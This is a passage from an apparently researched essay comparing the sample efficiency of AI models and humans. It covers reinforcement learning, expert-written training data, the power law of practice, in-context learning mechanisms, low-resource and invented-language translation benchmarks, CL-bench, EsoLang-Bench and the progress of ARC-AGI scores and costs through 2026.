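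At 768 attempts per step, that long wait amounts to about 350,000 attempts. The study is good evidence that reinforcement learning can add an ability, but that doing so can take a great many attempts. The new skills carried over to harder problems of the same type and to some combinations, but much less well to problems that required a different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) found something similar in mathematics. Training raised accuracy on rotating polygons by nearly 70 points, from 13%, but accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.

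Cai and colleagues used a different remedy for problems that a model never solves. In each of three rounds, they showed the model worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of its ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The gain did not come from practice alone, since a teacher supplied the worked solutions, but each model saw at most 60 of them.

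*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning can find strategies beyond the base model's reach if training continues long enough. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that scaling up reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they couldn't have done before with any amount of test-time computation. Yue and colleagues studied training runs on open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so their results don't set a limit on what much longer training can achieve.

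*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reconciles these findings most convincingly. A model that sometimes produces a full solution mainly needs practice to become reliable. One that has every component skill but never uses them together may learn to combine them if some of its attempts succeed. If a model lacks a component skill, it probably needs instruction first. In Qu's experiments, small models that had mastered every component did not improve with reinforcement learning when they never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning worked once they had been given a modest number of demonstrations of the combination.

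Learning to combine skills can also help a model with longer combinations than it trained on. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining two problems so that the answer to the first is needed to solve the second. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The amount of practice a skill requires depends largely on how far it is from what the model can already do, and ranges in published results from a few steps to hundreds of thousands of failures.

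### Hundreds of experts for each skill

Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that professional skills are often far beyond what pretrained models can do, and that developers close the gap with enormous amounts of expert work. Companies such as Mercor and Surge advertise for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, explain their reasoning and draw up marking schemes. When he complains about how models learn programming languages, he describes these experts as a hundred professors.

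Patel also points to how quickly developers catch up with one another. Epoch AI found that open models were only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that this is because progress comes mainly from data, which competitors can partly copy by collecting a model's answers, even though they can't see the techniques used to train it. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, since published research and staff who change jobs also spread methods quickly.

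Patel puts the data industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year without giving a source. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion the previous year and Scale AI about $870 million, so the figure is credible. But revenue measures what developers spend on data, which can exceed the minimum a model needs to learn from. A company that earns money from every improvement will keep paying for examples long after the model is competent, and one contract may cover hundreds of variants of a job, more than any single employee does.

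The comparison with a student also leaves out the many people who write, test and revise a good textbook. Much of what the experts produce for a model is closer to an exam and its marking scheme than to a lesson. Patel's estimate of hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task doesn't hold in every case, since R1-Zero averaged 26. That is still many more than the one or two attempts a student usually makes, and students don't normally have to work through 208,000 problems.

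His argument is strongest for skills that developers have had to add one at a time. If a pretrained model learned a new office task as an experienced employee does, a short explanation and a few corrected drafts would be enough, and developers would have little reason to hire hundreds of specialists. LIMO shows that a few hundred examples can be enough in mathematics, where text is plentiful and a program can check the answers, but nobody has shown that as few would be enough for drafting a merger agreement.

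### How people improve with practice

People also need a lot of practice to become very good at something. In 1981, the psychologists Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed that the time people take to do a task falls in a similar way across many skills:

T = B × N^(−a)

T is the time taken on attempt N, B is the time taken on the first attempt, and a is the rate of improvement. With a = 0.3, each tenfold increase in practice halves the time. Someone who takes 60 seconds on the first attempt would need about 30 on the tenth and 15 on the hundredth. In a 1959 study, Edward Crossman found that cigar makers kept getting faster for about two years, during which they made some 3 million cigars.

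This relationship, the power law of practice, may partly result from averaging. Andrew Heathcote and colleagues showed in 2000 that an exponential curve usually fits one person's improvement better, and that the average of many such curves can look like a power law. With either curve, the early attempts bring most of the improvement.

The law mostly describes how people get faster at something they can already do. A new cigar maker produces a usable cigar after a short demonstration, whereas Sun and colleagues' model failed hundreds of thousands of times before it could reliably solve a puzzle. People's advantage over models seems to be largest at the start, when an explanation can replace most of the failures, and smaller once both are refining a skill.

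Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found in 2007 that Argentine chess players had needed about 11,000 hours of practice on average to become masters. The fastest took about 3,000 hours and the slowest more than 23,000, so sample efficiency varied almost eightfold even among people who reached the same level. AlphaZero played 40 million games against itself, about 3,600 times as many as a person would play in 11,000 hours at one game per hour. But AlphaZero became far stronger than any human, so a fair comparison would count only the games it played before first reaching master level. It also learned without the books and recorded games that masters study.

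### Learning to drive

Patel says a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Britain's driving-test agency puts the average higher, at 45 hours of lessons plus 22 hours of private practice. By either count, a learner needs far less driving than Waymo or Tesla has used to train its cars.

The teenager has also spent about 16 years learning how objects move, what pedestrians tend to do and what a red light means. Even counting those years, Patel estimates that the companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. At 16 waking hours a day, 16 years is about 93,000 hours, so his estimate implies roughly 90 million to 900 million hours of driving data. A large fleet of customers' cars could record that much, but Patel gives no source for his estimate, and the companies do not publish how much of their data the training required.

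The two learners also have to reach different standards. A human learner passes after driving acceptably for less than an hour with an examiner in the car, and new drivers crash much more often than experienced ones. A driverless car has to cope with rare emergencies with nobody at the wheel, and in the United States people drive very roughly 100 million miles for each fatal crash. Much of a company's data goes towards handling those rare cases. A better comparison would be how much driving a system needs before it can pass an ordinary driving test.

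Hardware accounts for another part of the difference. The model has to run on a computer in the car and react within a fraction of a second, so developers train a fairly small network on a lot of data. If the earlier calculation for small language models carries over to driving, the network's size could explain a factor of hundreds in the data required, but a larger network would still need more than 67 hours of lessons.

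Byrnes objects that no known algorithm could learn to drive from a teenager's experience, and a bigger computer alone would not answer that objection. But the essayist he was responding to gives about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari system with a world model, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged system would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer.

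Nobody has tried this, so the estimate is only an informed guess. If it is correct, the system would need less total experience than the teenager, two years compared with sixteen, but far more time on the road.

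## Learning within a prompt

Reinforcement learning can take hundreds of thousands of attempts to add a skill, but a language model can pick up some new tasks from two or three examples in its prompt. This in-context learning looks much more like the way an educated adult learns. Whether the resemblance is more than superficial depends on how the model learns from the examples and how it performs on truly unfamiliar tasks.

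### How examples change the answer

Suppose someone invents a notation in which a wavy line between two words means that they swap places. The prompt does not explain this. It contains two solved cases and a new one:

```
fox ~ tin → tin fox
owl ~ map → map owl
cat ~ jug →
```

A capable model continues with "jug cat". In simplified form, it gets there as follows:

1. The model splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. At first these numbers reflect only the token itself and its position.
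2. In each layer of the network, a mechanism called attention scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then mixes in information from the relevant ones. The second "tin", for example, can pick up from the first that this word stood after the wavy line.
3. At the last arrow, attention gives high scores to the words that followed the earlier arrows. Both had stood after a wavy line, so the numbers at the last arrow come to represent something like "the word after the wavy line goes here".
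4. Attention then finds "jug", and the model gives it a high probability as the next token. The model adds "jug" to the text and repeats the process to get "cat".

The model's weights do not change as it processes the prompt. Without the two solved cases, the same model might continue the last line in many ways, such as by describing a cat beside a jug.

OpenAI's GPT-3 made this ability widely known in 2020. Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Tom Brown and colleagues instead put examples in GPT-3's prompt, typically between 10 and 100, and found that larger models improved more with them. They also told the model that to "farduddle" means to jump up and down really fast, and it wrote a sensible sentence about a little sister doing farduddles. Their paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, left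 open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training.

### What happens inside the model

One account treats in-context learning as recognition. Sang Michael Xie and colleagues at Stanford proposed in 2021 that a model learns many patterns in pretraining and uses the prompt to work out which one applies. By Bayes' rule:

Probability of a task given the examples ∝ probability of the task beforehand × probability of the examples if that is the task

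Suppose that in the training text, lines like those above keep the words in order 1,000 times as often as they swap them, and that each swapped example is 100 times as likely if swapping is the rule as if it is a slip. After one example, the odds against swapping fall from 1,000 to 1 to 10 to 1. After two, they are 10 to 1 in favour. Even a rule that started at a trillion to one against would be at 100 to 1 in favour after seven examples, which explains how learning can be so fast. But if the model gives a rule zero probability at the start, no number of examples can raise it. For a task unlike anything in training, this account therefore predicts that the model will settle on the nearest familiar task and that further examples won't help.

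Sewon Min and colleagues found in 2022 that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered the scores of the models they tested. The models seemed to take the topic and format from the examples and the answers from their training. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google reversed the labels, marking every positive film review as negative. Small models mostly kept giving the usual labels, but the largest ones gave the reversed labels. Large models can therefore take more from a prompt than which task to do, although they may have already learned the idea of doing the opposite from human writing.

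Another account is that attention carries out a learning procedure of its own. In training, gradient descent measures the error on some examples and moves the weights in the direction that reduces it. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attention layer can do an equivalent sum. Take the task of finding w in y = w × x, given that x = 1 goes with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 4. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.2 gives:

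w = 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2

The prediction for x = 3 is therefore 6. We can get the same prediction without ever storing w:

Prediction = 0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 6

After one training step, a network's answer to a new input can be a sum of the examples' answers, each weighted in proportion to how well its input matches the new one. Attention computes weighted sums of this kind, so a model can use it to produce the same answer without changing its own weights.

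Von Oswald and colleagues found that small networks trained on such problems behaved almost exactly like gradient descent. Lingfeng Shen, Aayush Mishra and Daniel Khashabi objected in 2023 that these networks were simplified and had been trained on nothing else. They pointed out that the order of the examples affects a real language model's answer, but wouldn't affect the result of a gradient step over all the examples at once. If large models do learn from prompts in a way that resembles gradient descent, they should learn tasks they weren't trained on, and improve with more examples, as long as they already represent the relevant features.

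In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the parts of language models responsible for in-context learning and described induction heads, pairs of attention components that continue a pattern. One component marks each token with the token before it. The other finds an earlier place where the current token appeared and raises the probability of the token that came next there. If "Zorb Klee" occurs once in a text, the circuit makes "Klee" likely after the next "Zorb". In the models they studied, these circuits formed at the point in training when in-context learning suddenly improved. The evidence that the circuits cause in-context learning is strong for small models and weaker for large ones.

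Copying works with nonsense words, so this account predicts that a model can handle completely unfamiliar vocabulary. It predicts much less success when the answer requires a calculation or a chain of new rules that the prompt doesn't demonstrate.

All three accounts may be partly right. In 2023, Allan Raventós and colleagues trained small networks on regression problems. Networks trained on few different problems treated each new one as though it were one of those few, as the recognition account predicts. Networks trained on more than a certain number of different problems began to solve new ones of the same kind. Another 2023 study, by Steve Yadlowsky and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also used simple problems. Its networks chose well among the families of functions they had trained on but did poorly on functions outside those families.

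### Learning a language from one book

Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *Machine Translation from One Book* (2023), Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave language models and one person the same material and asked them to translate between Kalamang and English. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the material includes a comprehensive grammar book, a bilingual word list and 375 sentences paired with their translations.

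The researchers scored translations from 0 to 100 by how many short sequences of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model they tested scored 44.7 into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the human learner scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole book in its prompt, scored slightly higher than the human into Kalamang. Newer models do not always do better. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, released in 2025, scored 46.7 into English and 50.8 into Kalamang in Meta's own tests.

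The human score is an unreliable reference point. Aycock, Stap and colleagues note in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) that each test set had only 50 short, easy sentences and that the person could learn from them during the test. Google later asked the same person, who was not fluent, to rate the translations, including their own.

Aycock and colleagues also tested which part of the book the models used. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the book's translated examples and its explanations of grammar separately. They also scored whole words and their order, so their scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

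| Material in the prompt | Length (words and punctuation) | Score into English | Score into Kalamang |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12.7 | 11.0 |
| Word list | 9,000 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| Grammar explanations | 81,300 | 27.5 | 22.6 |
| Translated examples from the book | 18,300 | 34.7 | 30.8 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| The book's sentence pairs, the word list and 400 more pairs | 29,400 | 46.6 | 40.7 |

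The book's explanations were less useful than a word list one-ninth as long. Adding them to the examples made no difference when the model translated into English. When it translated into Kalamang, the model scored 3.6 points higher with the whole book than with the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, because the whole book contains more of the words in the test. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when they gave the model the examples with a word-by-word analysis of each sentence.

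This is what we would expect if the model mainly matches words and continues patterns. It does not show that models can't use grammar at all. When Gemini had to choose between a real Kalamang sentence and the same sentence with its words rearranged, it did best with the examples plus a long list of grammatical features, such as the usual word order. The book was written for linguists, and a textbook for learners might have helped more. Gemini 1.5 Flash also predates reasoning models, which can work through a rule before they answer. We don't know how much the explanations helped the human learner, so we can't tell whether people and models differ here.

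The experiment also compared prompting with training. A small translation model, fine-tuned for an hour on the book's sentence pairs, scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, close to Gemini's score with the whole book in its prompt. But Gemini trained on those pairs scored 6 to 12 points lower than either the small model or Gemini with the same pairs in its prompt. When a large model has only about a thousand examples, it can learn more from them in its prompt than through training.

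### Invented languages

Invented languages allow a cleaner test of whether earlier knowledge helps. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) contains translated sentences in 21 of them. Interlingua borrows most of its vocabulary from European languages, so an English speaker can guess what "Tote le esseres human nasce libere" means. Kotava's inventor made up its words from scratch, and the same statement begins "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf".

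Ten open-weight models scored an average of 35.2 when translating into English from languages with borrowed vocabularies, and 14.5 from languages with made-up ones. When translating from English, they averaged 21.3 and 9.2. To check whether the models had seen more of the borrowed-vocabulary languages, Jeong and colleagues counted how often phrases from each language occurred in the pretraining text of one model, OLMo 2. Scores tended to be higher for languages whose phrases occurred more often, but only among those with borrowed vocabularies. Resemblance to familiar languages seems to have made exposure more useful.

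The researchers then looked up the closest dictionary entry for every word in a test sentence and put the entries in the prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, this raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on the made-up vocabularies and 5.1 on the borrowed ones. The model could use the entries to make up for some of the vocabulary it lacked, but the gain was much smaller than the original gap. Word lists are also an imperfect substitute for knowing a language. Toki Pona has only about 130 words, but each can mean so many things that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash translated into it better than out of it.

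### Rules that exist only in the prompt

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from the kind of material a new employee might receive. Experts wrote 500 documents, spending about 20 hours on each one and its tasks. Some describe the laws of an imaginary country or the syntax of a new programming language. Others alter real facts or come from very specialised fields. Models had to read the documents and complete 1,899 tasks based on them. Without the documents, a model solved less than 1% of the tasks.

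With it, the best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%, and the average across ten models was 17.2%. The models did worst when they had to infer a law from data or work within a simulated environment, solving about 11% of such tasks. They also did worse as the material grew longer. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer raised its score by only 2.5 points.

In one task, Gemini 3 Pro received the manual for a fleet of delivery drones and a request to send hazardous material in gusting wind, using a command that would override the safety checks. The model correctly refused because the manual contained no such command. But its safe plan left out the required airspace request and the drone's number and destination, so the model failed the task.

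These scores would be higher if answers could earn partial credit. Tasks have 16.6 requirements on average, and an answer that misses any of them gets no credit. A model that met each requirement 96% of the time, independently of the others, would pass only about half the tasks. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 met 76% of the individual requirements but passed 22.6% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one requirement. Three-quarters of those misses involved local rules rather than facts, such as a rule that a log must contain a particular warning phrase whenever an event number is missing.

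About 77% of such rules could not be guessed from the user's request, but almost all of them were in the document. When Zhong and colleagues had the model list the rules before it answered, the list covered 94% of them. They then had it write an answer, check it against the list and correct it, which raised the share of tasks passed to 28.1%. The best of twelve other methods, many of which search or reorganise the document, added less than one percentage point. GPT-5.1 could evidently find most of the rules but did not reliably apply them.

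Dou and colleagues say that humans naturally have this ability. But few people would remember every formatting rule in a 60,000-token manual, and we can't conclude that people learn better than models until we mark their answers just as strictly. The same caveat applies to *CL-bench Life* (2026), which uses group chats, scattered notes and activity logs instead of manuals. GPT-5.4 led with 19.3%, and ten models averaged 13.8%. Models often mixed up the people in group chats.

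Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* provides a better comparison with people. It uses an obscure card-based board game in which a player explores a wilderness and pursues up to 21 objectives that the rules do not list. Models and 13 people received nearly the same information, including the rulebook, and each played ten times. Only the better of the last two playthroughs counted. Early models scored far below an expert. GPT-6 Astra's average score is now above that of the median person, and it sometimes matches the best person's score. Some of the people had played the game before, which makes the result more impressive. But the models also took notes and played repeatedly, so the score measures more than how well they learned from the rulebook.

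### Unfamiliar programming languages

In programming, the same problem can be solved in different languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence. The best models solved all of them in Python. The researchers then asked for solutions in five languages that programmers invented largely as jokes. One of these, Brainfuck, has eight commands, each a single symbol. Another is Shakespeare, whose programs read like the script of a play. GitHub, the code-sharing site, has about 685,000 projects labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and 11 as Shakespeare.

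No model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the five languages when given that language's documentation in the prompt. Adding three solved examples raised the average by 0.8 points. When models could see the results of running their code and try again up to five times, the best score rose to 11.2%. In an earlier study that Sharma and Chopra cite, examples nearly doubled a model's accuracy in Pyth, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Pyth derives from Python, so the model could use the examples to connect new symbols to familiar ideas.

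This looked like strong evidence that in-context learning fails on tasks far from the training data. Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models a workspace where they could save files and run unlimited trial programs, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*. The researchers left out one language because its interpreter was too slow. On the other four, GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7%, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% and Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

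The strongest models often wrote Python programs to generate Brainfuck instead of writing the unfamiliar language themselves, and they reused parts of these programs on later problems. In one case, Opus wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then a Python program whose 24,500-character output passed. When Sharma and colleagues banned this strategy, GPT-5.4's score on Brainfuck fell from 79 problems out of 80 to 29. It had solved only two from documentation alone, so trial and error accounted for part of the improvement, and generating the code with Python accounted for most of the rest.

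Weaker models gained little from a written description of the strategy. With a library of working Python helpers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems, up from 12, but the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only 7, up from 4. These results fit the earlier finding about Cangjie, where models scored far higher with a manual and a compiler than from memory. They also show that a model can handle an unfamiliar task by turning it into a familiar one. A human programmer would probably do the same, since Brainfuck is hard for people too.

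### What pretraining pays for

On a generous reading of this evidence, models now learn from small amounts of material much as educated adults do. Both bring a lot of prior knowledge to a new task and can then manage with a manual and a few examples. Tanzer's human learner and the models that read the same Kalamang book had equal marginal data, and their scores were fairly close.

The opposing argument is that in-context learning looks sample-efficient only when the model's earlier training is left out of the count. The Kalamang book is about 100,000 words long. That is about one two-thousandth of the 200 million tokens of language that Patel estimates an adult has encountered, but less than a hundred-millionth of a 15-trillion-token training set. The model's quick learning depends on that earlier training, which supplied its English, its knowledge of how languages vary and its practice at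 continuing patterns. Dou and colleagues similarly describe context learning as applying the model's existing reasoning ability to new knowledge.

People using a model may not care how much training it needed before it could learn quickly from a prompt, because the developer has already done that training. The amount still matters for what the model can learn next. If the fast learning works only near the training data, each skill outside that region needs more training, and those are the skills for which people would most want to avoid it.

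### How performance falls with distance

We can decide between these readings by giving people and models the same material and tools, setting them a series of steadily less familiar tasks, and measuring how quickly each group's performance falls. If models decline no faster than people, pretraining has given them a general ability to learn. If they decline much faster, they depend more on having seen something similar.

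People learn more slowly when their prior knowledge is less useful. In the video game experiment by Dubey and colleagues, hiding all the familiar cues made players 11 times slower. The US Foreign Service Institute, which trains diplomats, allows English speakers 600 to 750 hours of classes to learn Spanish and about 2,200 for Japanese. Japanese takes roughly three times as long because it is less similar to English, but people still learn it.

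In 2024, Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and language models the same letter puzzles. For example, if "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm". Lewis and Mitchell then reordered some letters of the alphabet, showed the new order in the prompt and asked similar questions. People did about as well as they had with the usual alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 got worse as the alphabet became less familiar. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu replied that the models had trouble with counting positions in a list rather than with seeing the analogy, and that GPT-4 did well once it could write and run code.

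The reply weakens the case that models can't reason about unfamiliar alphabets, but the difference in performance without tools remains. EsoLang-Bench showed the same pattern on a larger scale. Scores fell sharply when models had only documentation, but the best model scored nearly perfectly once it could run programs. The score with tools is the relevant one for practical purposes, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about learning, because code lets a model turn the problem into one it knows well.

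A stricter test would also have to keep difficulty constant. Brainfuck is both rarer than Python and harder to write, so either could explain a low score. The invented human languages avoid some of this problem because they can all express the same ordinary sentences. Researchers could give English speakers and frontier models the same word lists and translated examples in Interlingua and Kotava, then count how many examples each group needs to reach a fixed score. Comparing how much that number rises from Interlingua to Kotava would show which group's learning depends more on what it already knew.

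## Learning a rule from a few examples: ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In ARC puzzles, people and machines see the same few examples of an unfamiliar rule and must apply it to a new case. Chollet published the first set, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. For five years AI systems did much worse than people on these puzzles, but by late 2026 the best systems solved more than 90% of each set. It is less clear how much of that improvement came from better learning and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

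### The format

Each puzzle has two or more example pairs, usually three (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that the puzzle's rule produces from it. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each square has one of ten colours. The test-taker gets a new input and has two attempts to build the correct output.

Here is an invented puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. As in the ARC files, numbers stand for colours: 0 is black (empty), 1 blue, 2 red, 3 green, 4 yellow and 5 grey. The inputs are on top and the outputs are below.

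```
Example 1      Example 2      Example 3      Test
0 3 0 0 0      0 0 0 2 0      5 5 5 5 5      0 0 0 5 0
0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 0 0      4 0 0 5 0
0 0 0 0 0      5 5 5 5 5      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 0 5 0
5 5 5 5 5      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0      0 0 0 5 0

0 3 0 0 0      0 0 0 2 0      5 5 5 5 5      ?
0 3 0 0 0      0 0 0 2 0      0 0 1 0 0
0 3 0 0 0      5 5 5 5 5      0 0 1 0 0
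5 5 5 5 5      0 0 0 0 0      0 0 1 0 0
```

After the first two examples, the rule might be that a coloured square grows downwards until it meets the grey bar. The third example rules that out, because the blue square grows upwards. The simplest remaining rule is that the square grows towards the bar, wherever the bar is. In the test the bar is vertical, so the yellow square has to grow sideways, which none of the examples show. The second row of the answer is 4 4 4 5 0, and the other rows stay the same.

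Each puzzle has its own rule, so the solution to one gives little direct help with the next. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of ARC-AGI-1, but its rules have more steps. Some puzzles require applying several rules in sequence, and others use a shape as a symbol whose meaning the solver has to work out from the examples.

The foundation publishes some puzzles for practice and keeps others hidden. ARC-AGI-2 has 120 "semi-private" puzzles, which the foundation has sent to companies' servers to test commercial models, so they could have leaked. Another 120 are fully private, and the foundation uses them to calculate the final scores in its competitions.

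### How well people do

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes a person about 30 seconds on average and an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle about 300, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. Two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles solved 97% and 98% of them, and between them they solved every one. Scores were lower in a larger study. In 2024, Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University gave 1,729 people puzzles from the two public ARC-AGI-1 sets. With three attempts at each puzzle, participants solved on average 76% of the puzzles from the easier set and 64% from the harder one.

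For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation tested more than 400 members of the public in San Diego, and paid them for attending and for each puzzle they solved. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two people solved. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 therefore partly reflects how the foundation selected the puzzles. The average tester solved about 60%, so a machine that scores 60% has matched a typical person, although at least two people solved each puzzle it failed.

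### Searching for a program

The first successful method was to search for a short computer program that solves each puzzle. A developer writes a library of simple operations, such as rotating a grid, finding the longest line or extending a square until it meets another colour. The computer then tries combinations of these until it finds one that turns every example input into the right output, and runs it on the test input. The winner of a 2020 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, solved about 20% of the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles this way. Most competitors used similar methods for the next three years.

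The search soon becomes too large. A library of 100 operations allows a million sequences of three operations and a trillion of six. The method also depends heavily on which operations the developer includes, because the search can't find a rule that needs an operation missing from the library.

Language models made the search for programs more targeted. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle, keep those that fitted the examples and correct those that came close. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles, whereas GPT-4o on its own solved about 5% of ARC-AGI-1.

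Search without a neural network has improved too. The system in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) evolves programs and prefers those that describe the grids most briefly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Its developers supplied pattern detectors based on core knowledge, so much of the knowledge it needed was built in.

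### Test-time training

The best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 33% to 55.5% during the foundation's 2024 competition, ARC Prize (2024) reports. The team with that score did not publish its method, so first prize went to a team called the ARChitects, with 53.5%. Both used test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights separately for each puzzle. On the invented puzzle above, it would work roughly as follows:

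1. The program makes a temporary copy of a model that has already trained on other ARC puzzles.
2. It hides the output of one example and has the copy predict it from the other two examples. Hiding each output in turn gives three practice puzzles.
3. It makes more practice puzzles by rotating, reflecting and recolouring all the grids in each one together.
4. It trains the copy on these puzzles for a short time.
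5. The copy answers several rotated and recoloured versions of the test. The program reverses the changes, picks the answer that best fits all the versions and discards the copy.

Rotating the examples by a quarter turn gives practice puzzles with upright bars and lines that grow sideways, so the test is no longer a new situation for the model. This works because the developers know that rotating or recolouring a whole puzzle leaves its logic intact, and that knowledge counts as a prior. The model still gets only three examples of the rule, but the developers use extra computation to get more from them. In 2024, Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT found that test-time training could make a model up to six times as accurate on ARC puzzles as the same model with ordinary training.

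### Reasoning models

On 20 December 2024, the foundation reported that a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had solved 75.7% of the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 87.5% with much more computation. The model wrote out possible rules and checked them against the examples, with no change to its weights. With the larger amount of computation, it made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle and wrote about 57 million tokens in total for each one, whereas people solve such puzzles in about half a minute. The model would use more tokens on four puzzles than the 200 million that Patel estimates an adult has encountered.

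OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this because the foundation publishes those puzzles to show test-takers the format and the concepts involved. But a person seeing an ARC puzzle for the first time hasn't had that practice.

The ARC Prize Foundation regards o3 and its predecessor o1 as the first language models with some ability to adapt to new tasks. It reports that in March 2026 the newest models still did badly on ARC-AGI-1 when they answered without long reasoning. Larger pretraining runs alone were therefore not enough to do well on the test, and most of the improvement came from long reasoning.

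Models' scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2, where the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 solved only about 3% of the puzzles. The average person scored about the same on both benchmarks, although the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles took ten times as long. This looks like the pattern in the letter puzzles with reordered alphabets, where models fell behind as the material became less familiar. But ARC-AGI-2 was designed to be hard for AI and solvable by people, so its design accounts for part of the difference.

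### Synthetic puzzles and refinement loops

Developers responded to ARC-AGI-2 by making their own training puzzles. The winners of the 2025 competition, an NVIDIA team called NVARC, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic puzzles and then used test-time training. Their training set contained about 3.2 million puzzles, including rotated and recoloured copies. A person who spent 300 seconds on each would need 30 years without a break. NVARC solved 24% of the private puzzles, and the next-best team solved 16.5%.

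Commercial models did better but cost more. According to ARC Prize (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score for a model without extra software, at 37.6%. Poetiq, a small company, raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% by adding a refinement loop, a program that has the model propose a solution, tests it on the example pairs and sends back the errors for another try. The examples make this possible because a rule that fails on any of them must be wrong. Later that month, Poetiq combined its software with GPT-5.2 and solved 75% of the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

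The remaining gap closed in 2026. An updated Gemini 3 Deep Think solved 84.6% of the semi-private puzzles in February. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 95.8% in November, according to a foundation result quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model. On 4 December the foundation announced the results of its last competition on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, solved 91.25% of the private puzzles, up from NVARC's 24% a year earlier. Four teams passed 85%, the target since the competition began. ARC Prize bars entries from using the internet, so none could call a model such as Astra or Claude.

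### What each puzzle costs

A system that tries thousands of solutions to every puzzle may score well without learning efficiently. The costs in the table cover only the work done during the test.

| System | Date | Benchmark | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, high compute | December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 87.5% | about $4,500 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
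| NVARC | November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.0% | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 54% | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Chen's competition entry | December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | at most about $0.42 |

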